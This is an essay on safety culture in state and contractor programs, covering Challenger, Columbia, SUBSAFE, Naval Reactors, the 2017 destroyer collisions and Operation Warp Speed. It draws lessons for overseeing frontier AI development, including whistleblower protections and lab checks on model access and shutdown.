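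In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) attributes the Challenger accident to the "normalization of deviance," in which a group comes to accept a known departure from its own standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. The book was first published in 1996, and Vaughan later added a preface about Columbia.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each one from steel segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings, the second ring serving as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. When it did, they kept raising the amount of damage they would accept:

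- **1977.** A test showed that pressure inside the booster opened the joint slightly instead of closing it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Thiokol disagreed and kept it.
- **November 1981.** On the second shuttle flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. Marshall did not enter this in its problem-tracking system.
- **December 1982.** Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. Three months later, NASA waived its rule requiring a backup.
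- **February 1984.** Gas damaged two more rings. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying.
- **January 1985.** In the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), gas got past the first ring in two joints between segments. Thiokol called this "not desirable but … acceptable".
- **April 1985.** In a joint at the booster's nozzle, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

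The margin that justified flying in 1984 was the difference between 0.095 and 0.090 inches, or about 6 percent. Mulloy later told the commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He got that figure by comparing a more favorable test result with the worst damage found so far in a joint between segments, not the worst that Thiokol had predicted.

In Vaughan's account, the same cycle repeated. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officials acknowledged it, a review of the evidence followed, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Reviewers each time compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, not with the original requirement that gas should never reach the rings. Nobody had to decide to abandon that requirement, because each step away from it was small.

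A safety check made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks. In 1984 the test pressure was officially raised in the joints between segments, so that the putty protecting the rings could not hide a leak. But the air also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through. One of the first nine flights had damage in these joints, compared with more than half of the flights after the change. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure to make sure the joints passed the leak test.

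The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the calculation used earlier for nuclear weapons, 24 flights without a disaster could not rule out a risk as high as 12 percent per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette.

Some people did object. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew, and asked for a team to fix it. Thiokol formed one, but in October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, but said so only to colleagues who had no power to stop the shipments. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request,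 told the commission that he did it "because I was asked to".

### The teleconference of January 27

Forecasters expected temperatures in the 20s Fahrenheit on the morning of the launch. The evening before, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the rings by telephone. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

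George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching. Thompson sketched the joint and Boisjoly showed photographs of soot from earlier flights, but both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching. The most senior manager, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

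As before Soyuz 1, people with doubts had to justify a delay. Lund later explained that Thiokol usually had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that night, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol could not prove it; Boisjoly had admitted that he could not quantify his concern, and somebody pointed out that gas had also passed a ring at 75°F.

Better evidence was available. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, and among those, temperature seemed to make no difference. The commission looked at all 24 flights. All four of the coldest had damage in the joints between segments, but only three of the other 20 did. One of those 20 is uninformative because its boosters sank. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest of the remaining 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

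(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. Even this could not predict what would happen at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at launch, because nobody had flown anywhere near that cold. But it was a strong reason to wait.

Late that night, Mulloy and his superior called the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the ships that were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials had the final say, and all four told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

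### Conformity or rule-breaking

Vaughan set out to study misconduct in the Challenger accident but changed her mind. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that she found apparent violations had followed NASA's own rules. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says she had to start calling the violations "alleged". Her finding differs from a common view of the accident, in which managers under pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives. The commission's conclusion that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer" fits that view.

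For example, NASA had an official procedure for issuing the waivers, though they look reckless in hindsight. Mulloy testified that he did not tell Aldrich about the dispute because no launch rule covered the joint's temperature and because managers at his level regularly settled such problems themselves. The engineers conformed too. Boisjoly told the commission that managers had the right to hear his advice and then decide, so he saw no point in going further.

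Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the way an organization divides its work unintentionally hides information. In February 1985, for instance, Thiokol's 18-page briefing on the damaged rings warned about cold weather. By the time it reached the top review, it was a single page that did not mention temperature.

Vaughan's account leaves room for some blame. The commission found that NASA's rules required Marshall to report the launch constraint to Aldrich's level, and Marshall apparently did not. Somebody also marked the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy called an error. But few of the decisions that led to the accident required anyone to break a rule. Vaughan thinks schedule and budget pressure worked gradually, by changing what people considered normal, rather than mainly through a single reckless choice.

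If she is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have been enough, and NASA also needed a reviewer to compare each flight with the original requirement. An AI developer could drift in the same way if it slightly raised its limit for a dangerous capability each time it released a model without an accident.

### Columbia

NASA's original requirements allowed no debris to hit the shuttle during launch. But the shuttle's external fuel tank shed insulating foam on almost every flight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Findings*. NASA usually replaced some damaged tiles afterward and came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a piece of foam dented a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later damaged Columbia. NASA did not classify the incident as a serious anomaly and flew again the next month.

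About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of foam up to 27 inches long hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA (2013) case study. The foam broke the wing's heat protection, but nobody could see the damage from the ground. Engineers analyzing the strike wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), two managers asked the Defense Department for pictures of the shuttle without going through Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team. Ham asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers studying the foam strike. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

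The engineers then learned that they would get pictures only if they showed a "mandatory need". Without pictures, they could not show how bad the damage was, so they could not prove that they needed any. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because, he told investigators, he did not want to jump the chain of command. NASA's top safety official heard about the possible request and left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

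The managers did consider the foam. Ham asked whether NASA could rule out dangerous damage from it, and a colleague replied with an emphatic no. But a tile expert expected only minor damage, and Ham reportedly said that nothing could be done even if pictures showed a problem. She also worried about losing time for the crew's experiments. A study for the board later found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

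NASA was also under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station. Its leaders had promised to launch an important module by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. Grounding the shuttle because of foam would have threatened the schedule.

NASA had also cut costs, reducing the number of headquarters staff working on the shuttle from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2003. An independent team warned in 2000 that NASA must not accept a risk only because earlier flights had succeeded. It also wanted NASA's safety office to become an independent overseer again, not just an auditor.

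The Columbia accident board considered management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It criticized "blocked or ineffective communications channels", as quoted by Spaceflight Now. The physicist Sally Ride, who served on both the Columbia and Challenger inquiries, heard "echoes" of Challenger. NASA had redesigned the booster joints after the 1986 Challenger accident, but it still asked worried engineers to prove that a flight was dangerous.

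### When subordinates speak

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken call this wider problem organizational silence. In a 2000 theoretical paper of that title, they argue that silence often begins with managers who dislike criticism and believe that they know best, that employees are self-interested, and that agreement is healthy. These managers centralize decisions and give employees few ways to respond. Employees compare their experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and even newcomers then learn to stay quiet.

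Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed this with interviews of 40 employees, published in 2003. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their superiors. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that people can stay silent even when they don't expect to be fired for speaking up.

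Amy Edmondson studied psychological safety, a shared belief that a team will not punish people for admitting mistakes or asking questions. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight hospital units, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors. Instead, they had higher recorded error rates. A researcher who did not know the results then observed the units and found that staff discussed mistakes more openly in those with more recorded errors. The better-led units were probably more willing to report errors, not more careless. The same may be true of some laboratories with many recorded accidents.

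Her larger study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), used surveys, interviews and observation to examine 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of psychologically safe teams were more likely to seek feedback, discuss errors and ask for help, and teams that did these things received better ratings from the people who used or supervised their work. But all the teams belonged to one company, and success may also make people feel safer.

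These findings only partly explain the NASA cases. Boisjoly and Thompson spoke plainly, so the main problem that night was that nobody with authority had to answer them. Psychological safety might have helped more with Rocha's unsent email, or when NASA asked whether anyone disagreed.

### What classification adds

The Columbia accident is a small example of how secrecy can interfere with safety. The board found that nobody in the flight's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military's cameras could do. Managers assumed that the pictures would be poor, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked. But secrecy was not an absolute barrier. Spaceflight Now reports that Wayne Hale, one of the managers who asked for pictures, held a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request them. Furniss reported testimony from the board's chairman that the US agency that handled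 satellite imagery had also offered to help.

In a classified program, people normally learn only what they need for their jobs. This limits what a spy or a disloyal employee can take, but it also makes structural secrecy official policy. An engineer who sees an odd result may not be allowed to find out whether another team has seen it too.

Classification also reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. Suppose each qualified reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing a flaw in a safety argument, independently of the others. At least one of ten cleared readers would notice it 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and at least one of 100 outside readers more than 99 percent of the time. Real readers share assumptions, so the difference would be smaller, but cleared experts who trained together probably share the most assumptions.

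An employee who objects also risks losing a security clearance, and with it the ability to work anywhere in the field. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing a federal worker's appeal could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Courts have since been very reluctant to review those reasons themselves.

Employees of American intelligence agencies do have legal ways to object, but these are narrow:

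- **The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998** lets employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to Congress. They normally go first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Despite its name, the act did not itself ban retaliation.
- **Presidential Policy Directive 19**, which President Obama signed in 2012, banned retaliation, including through clearances. A panel of three inspectors general can review a case, but it can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head.
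- **Later laws** put much of this protection into statute in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. The 2014 law left enforcement to the president.

A 2019 complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine exposed a weakness in the 1998 act. The intelligence inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, relying on a Justice Department opinion, did not send it to Congress on time. Lawmakers received it weeks later, after the dispute over its handling had become public. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

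These channels may also work poorly for an engineer who thinks an AI model needs another month of testing. They work best for reports of lawbreaking, serious abuse or false statements to Congress, and, as with the O-rings, everyone may have followed the rules.

### What AI company staff can do

Employees of AI companies can resign and say why, and several have. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail.

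Their freedom to speak has limits. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, even though his shares, by his account, made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. But employees still have to protect trade secrets, and those who hold shares may lose money if their warnings hurt the company.

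California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars large developers of frontier AI from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The law does not give the same protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper, or to every employee who might notice a problem. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would cover more workers and would protect reports about AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations of law.

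Classifying the work would make resignation much less useful. Leike could tell the public why he left, but an employee of a classified project who described an untested model could go to prison. This could happen under soft nationalization as well as in a centralized project, because company staff might need clearances to keep working on their own models. Even without classification, resignation is a weak safeguard, because it draws attention to a problem but does not stop a training run, and the company loses a person who was worried about safety.

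### The reply from NASA and the Navy

Supporters of state control can point out that NASA was a civilian agency whose launches were on television. Thiokol was a private company, and its managers overruled its engineers to please a customer. Neither accident required classification or military command. Moving AI from companies to the state would therefore not create this problem, though adding secrecy could make it harder to correct.

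Openness helped after the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission questioned engineers and managers in public, and NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months while it redesigned the booster joint. The new joint did not cause another accident. Managers' treatment of dissent was harder to change, and even a public inquiry did not change it permanently.

Some military units handle dissent better than NASA did. On American aircraft carriers, even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing if something looks wrong. In a well-known case, a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched. Although his report had disrupted operations, the officers commended him the next day at a ceremony in front of the people who would have to make similar reports.

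However, a carrier crew can usually resume landings soon after a halt, while Thiokol's recommendation might have delayed the shuttle for months. An order to stop training a frontier model during a race with another country would be more like the shuttle delay, so a junior employee's right to object would probably need support from someone whose career did not depend on the schedule.

The Columbia board studied organizations that manage dangerous technology well, including the Navy's SUBSAFE program for submarine safety. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. Mulloy had waived his own launch constraint six times, which he could not have done under that arrangement.

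## State programs with strict safety discipline: naval reactors and SUBSAFE

The Navy programs that the Columbia board admired are the best evidence that a military organization can be strict about safety for decades. Naval Reactors oversees every nuclear reactor in the American fleet, and SUBSAFE certifies that submarines can keep water out and return to the surface. Both operated through the Cold War, under the same rivalry that hurried the missile programs. But in the summer of 2017, 17 sailors died in two collisions involving Navy ships that neither program covered.

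### One office for every reactor

In 1948 the Navy put Captain Hyman Rickover in charge of a small nuclear power branch. He also obtained authority within the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled reactor research, so that one office could follow a reactor from the first design to disposal. He ran the program for more than 33 years. When he retired in 1982, an executive order preserved the director's powers, and Congress later put them into law. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years, much longer than most admirals stay in a post, so a director who approves a doubtful design may still be in charge when its problems appear.

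Bowman described the office to Congress in 2003, when he was its director (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). About 380 people worked at headquarters, and about 50 people, including representatives at shipyards and laboratories, reported directly to him. Captains of nuclear-powered ships also had to report to him on their reactors, so he could learn of a fault without relying on the fleet's chain of command. His staff gave him a copy of every recommended action before issuing it, a practice Rickover began in 1949. When engineers disagreed, Bowman heard the facts on both sides before he decided. He said nobody feared reprisal for dissent, though his staff would be better judges of that than he was.

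Bowman interviewed the officers who applied and made the final choice himself. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), as Naval Reactors is officially called, recruits spend 24 weeks at its nuclear power school and another 24 learning to run an operating reactor. They must qualify on that reactor before they join a ship, then qualify again on the ship's own plant. Headquarters later gives officers an engineering examination, so a captain who is short of engineers cannot pass officers himself.

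The reactors are also fairly tolerant of mistakes. The Navy uses pressurized water both to cool them and to slow neutrons to the speeds that sustain the chain reaction. Hotter water slows fewer neutrons, so a rise in temperature tends to reduce power, whereas extra boiling at Chernobyl increased it.

### A record that outsiders can only partly check

By December 2024 the Navy's ships had traveled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power, and its reactors had run for over 7,600 reactor-years. The Navy had 97 reactors in use at that time. In 2003 Bowman told Congress that the ships had operated "without a reactor accident", and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted this.

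By the method used earlier for nuclear weapons, 7,600 reactor-years without an accident cannot rule out a risk as high as one in 2,500 per reactor-year. With 97 reactors, that would mean an accident about every 26 years. The real risk may be far lower, but showing that would require evidence from the design and the training.

The official claim also leaves out the sinking of the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. The Thresher's reactor had probably shut down during a flood, which left the submarine without propulsion. The shutdown may have protected the reactor exactly as its designers intended, so the sinking does not count as a reactor accident.

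Naval Reactors writes and enforces its own safety standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, does not license the Navy's reactors, and much about them is classified. GAO, Congress's auditor, has reviewed parts of the program on land. GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at a training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, who described leaks of radioactive water and frequent unplanned shutdowns. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991) reported that the program's laboratories and sites met radiation standards and found no evidence of unsafe radiological operations.

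The public depends mostly on what the Navy reports about the reactor safety of its nuclear-powered ships at sea. More than 150 foreign ports admit these ships, and a large radioactive release there would be hard to hide, but a smaller fault in mid-ocean could stay secret.

### How SUBSAFE works

Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that this did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of those checked were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints throughout the submarine.

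The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then shorted electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. It covers only the structures and systems that keep water out and let a submarine recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors. For each part and weld that SUBSAFE covers, an inspector needs a record, such as a test result or a form signed by the worker. Without that record the Navy will not certify the work, in Sullivan's words, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

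Three separate offices take part in certification:

- **The technical authority** sets the requirements and decides whether to allow any departure from them.
- **The program manager** handles cost and schedule, and has to show that the submarine meets the requirements.
- **The safety and quality office** audits the submarine, the shipyards and even headquarters.

Any of them can stop the certification until the others resolve its concern. The Navy reviews the evidence once before sea trials and again before it lets the submarine operate without restrictions. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repair has to document the work and restore the system to its certified condition. Only people inside the Navy can stop a submarine from sailing, but some of them can do so without having to answer for the delay.

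### Before and after 1963

Sixteen American submarines sank from causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. The Navy has lost one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

Sullivan does not count the loss of Scorpion against SUBSAFE because the Navy had not certified the submarine and the evidence suggests a cause that the program would not have prevented. That reasoning is fair for judging whether certification works, but less fair as a defense of the Navy, which had postponed Scorpion's full safety refit, partly to return it to service sooner. The Navy let uncertified submarines keep sailing with limits on their depth and maneuvers.

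The comparison with 1915 also makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was, because many of the early boats were primitive. After World War II the Navy lost only three submarines in 18 years: Cochino after a fire, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now instead of one. If the risk had never changed, there would be about a 4 percent chance of at least three of the four losses falling in those 18 years. So the improvement is probably real, though better designs and training may account for some of it.

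SUBSAFE's discipline also slipped. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had just made the safety and quality office independent, in September 1985, and the Challenger accident made the review more urgent. The slippage resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, but auditors discovered it before anyone died.

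The Navy's checks did not catch everything. For about 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. A colleague noticed altered records in 2017, and the metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021. The required paperwork existed but was false, and the Navy had relied on it to certify submarines.

### What the Columbia board took from the Navy

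NASA was already studying SUBSAFE when it lost Columbia. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange began in August 2002, according to its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). Forty Navy staff were at the Kennedy Space Center for briefings on shuttle safety during the week of Columbia's last launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA's new technical authority to control waivers, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would have taken judgments like the one about the October 2002 foam strike away from people responsible for the schedule.

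The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. The board reported that 2.9 percent of launches with this check failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The figures came from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and the two groups may have used different rockets, so the check probably explains only part of the gap.

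Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE organize independence differently. Naval Reactors was independent of the fleet, but it designed the reactors whose safety it judged. Bowman opposed leaving safety to a separate department and wanted every engineer to be responsible for it. He did keep a small group of safety analysts to check that colleagues were not "normalizing" threats, and since 1996 the program had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people.

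### Conditions for strict discipline

State ownership does not explain this record. The Soviet navy was also state-run, competed in the same arms race and used similar reactors, but its accidents were much worse. In July 1961, a leak in the reactor cooling system of the submarine K-19 exposed the crew to intense radiation, and eight men died within weeks. In 1985, a submarine's reactor exploded during refueling near Vladivostok and killed ten people.

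The American programs had several advantages that helped them enforce strict rules:

- **A measurable hazard.** Instruments can measure radiation, and an inspector can test whether a pipe joint is sound.
- **Known physics.** Engineers could calculate how much pressure a hull would bear or how a reactor would respond to a change in temperature, then build in a margin.
- **Stable designs.** The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the 1950s, then settled on pressurized water for every later warship. The Naval Sea Systems Command counts 33 designs of reactor core in 75 years.
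- **Permission to be late.** Bowman told Congress that his engineers asked for more time or money when they needed it. Suppliers take four to eight years to make the heaviest components.

Rickover took Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, to sea in 1955, less than seven years after his branch opened. Even on that short schedule, his team first built and ran a full-size prototype of the reactor on land to test whether it was sound.

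It is also easier to allow a delay when it does little harm. If a submarine misses its sailing date, dozens of others are still available. Yet Thresher's inspectors were not allowed to cause a delay even for a task as simple as checking pipes, though the hazard was measurable and the physics was known.

### The collisions of 2017

On June 17, 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. Nine weeks later, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. Both ships were based at Yokosuka, Japan, and neither was nuclear-powered.

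GAO told Congress in September 2017 that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June. The ships kept sailing because demand for them was high, which left little time for training. The nuclear-powered carrier Ronald Reagan shared their home port, but its reactor operators had to meet Naval Reactors' standards, which local commanders did not control. Both groups were in the Navy and faced the same regional pressures. The main difference was that someone outside the fleet could insist that the reactor operators be qualified.

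The McCain's crew was also exhausted and poorly trained on a new steering system. About an hour before the collision, the captain put the system in backup mode, which removed some safeguards and let several stations take over the steering. The sailors became confused about which station controlled each propeller. They could steer only with touch screens, which gave less physical feedback than mechanical controls.

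### Accidents that begin in the design

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that such accidents often begin years earlier, when the military buys the software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators test it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. The Navy announced the contract for the McCain's type of navigation system in 2008, and those modernizing the system did not consult the Navy's own experts on how people use machines. When the Navy surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

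Ding finds the same pattern in two earlier cases. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed in the 1970s for the display to show it. He recalled that after the Navy received the software requirements, it discussed them with RCA in one meeting of a few hours.

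In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down the British jet mentioned earlier and an American jet, killing the American pilot. Training exercises had already shown that the Patriot was bad at telling friendly aircraft from enemies. A Pentagon task force could not understand why nobody had fixed the problem.

The fourth case is a success. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force planned flights with software that its Kessel Run unit had developed in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, engineers made repairs within 12 hours, based on what users told them they needed.

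Ding's evidence is strongest on the Vincennes. GAO criticized the testing of Aegis in a report based on interviews from before the shootdown, so hindsight did not shape its criticism. The Navy's 153-page investigation mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA. However, three accidents and one success, all American, cannot show how often waterfall development causes accidents. Kessel Run's software was also proven in only one operation. The Fitzgerald collision is another reason for caution, because touch-screen steering played no part in it. Poor training and overwork probably endangered both destroyers, and the McCain's controls made its crew's mistakes more likely.

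The theory still helps us judge state control of AI. Under soft nationalization, AI companies could end up like RCA, building to requirements an agency wrote years before any soldier or analyst used the system. An agency could avoid this by letting operators try early versions, but Ding found that established contractors and procurement officials often have reasons to keep the old method.

### Which pattern AI development resembles

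Training a frontier model has little in common with building a naval reactor. Testers can measure some dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, but they have no agreed measure of alignment. Engineers cannot predict a new model's behavior the way they can calculate how a hull will respond to pressure, and developers replace their models within months. A laboratory racing a rival may also have nothing else that matches the rival's latest model, so each delay would set it back more than a late submarine sets back the Navy.

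Frontier AI looks more like the McCain's software, since people discover many of its faults by using it. AI companies already learn from millions of users and update their models often, which fits Ding's advice. A secret government project would have fewer users and might learn more slowly. However, ordinary use mostly reveals common, visible faults and is a poor way to find a rare failure that could be catastrophic the first time. Ding also doubts that continual updates suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

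Rules like SUBSAFE's could still govern some parts of an AI laboratory. An inspector can check who can copy a model's files, whether a test environment is connected to the internet, and whether the shutdown procedure works. The people responsible could sign for each item, and an office with no responsibility for the release date could refuse to let training begin until the evidence was complete. These rules would not cover alignment, just as SUBSAFE does not cover fires or reactors, so a model could pass every check and still behave in ways its developers did not intend.

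## Operation Warp Speed: urgency with the safety trials kept

The Navy can usually delay a submarine until its paperwork is complete, but in 2020 every month without a Covid-19 vaccine meant thousands more deaths. On May 15, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Vaccine development had typically taken about ten years or longer, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020). Americans outside the trials began getting Covid-19 shots on December 14, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

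A four-star general was Operation Warp Speed's chief operating officer, and the president wanted a vaccine before an election. The vaccines still went through large trials, so the program is the best counterexample to the claim that urgency forces governments to drop safety tests.

### Where the time came from

A company normally tests a vaccine on animals and then on people in three phases, with fewer than 100 volunteers at first and thousands at the end. It usually reviews each set of results before paying for the next step, because the later steps cost much more. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the program saved time:

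- **Several candidates.** The government backed six vaccines that used three different technologies. More than 65 percent of vaccine candidates normally fail, according to GAO. If each of six has a 35 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.65⁶, or about 92 percent. The real chances were not independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same viral protein.
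- **Overlapping trials.** Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. One company took three weeks over a review that might normally take six months.
- **Early manufacturing.** Companies made doses on a large scale while the trials were still running.
- **Military help.** The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants. Officials also used the Defense Production Act to move 18 supply contracts to the front of the line.

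Some of the speed had other causes. The companies already knew their technologies from earlier vaccines. Widespread infection also shortened the trials, because researchers can judge a vaccine only after enough volunteers have fallen ill. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took part in the program only by selling it doses, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Paying for failure in advance

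HHS said in a fact sheet that running the steps at the same time "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". Suppose a plant costs $400 million, takes six months to build and is useless if the vaccine fails, and the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of failing. A company that waits for the trial results builds the plant only half the time, so its expected cost is $200 million, while a company that builds at once always pays $400 million.

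Building early therefore costs an extra $200 million on average. It delivers a successful vaccine six months sooner, an average gain of three months after accounting for the chance of failure. This is worthwhile if each month gained is worth more than about $67 million. A month is worth far more than that in a pandemic, but the company would collect only a small part of the benefit, so the government had good reason to pay.

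Federal agencies had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and some of it bought nothing Americans could use. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists $1.2 billion for 300 million doses from AstraZeneca, whose vaccine the United States never authorized. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore plant contaminated as many as 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine. The plant could not ship vaccine without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the mistake wasted doses but did not injure patients.

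Volunteers took on some extra risk. At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying partly on data from other vaccines made the same way. One company did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose, so it may have given people more than they needed. But all six companies tested their vaccines on small groups before starting large trials.

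### What the companies had to show

In an emergency, the law lets the FDA authorize a vaccine that "may be effective" if its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency set a much higher standard for Covid-19 vaccines. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), its guidance to companies that October, called for:

- an efficacy of at least 50 percent, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30 percent;
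- a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, so that researchers would have watched half the volunteers for that long or longer;
- at least a month of safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people;
- about five or more severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, to help check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse.

Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the rate of illness compared with a placebo. In Pfizer's trial, 8 vaccinated volunteers and 162 in a placebo group of nearly the same size fell ill, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or about 95 percent. The FDA had announced the 50 percent efficacy minimum in June, before the large American trials began, so no company could choose its definition of success after seeing the results.

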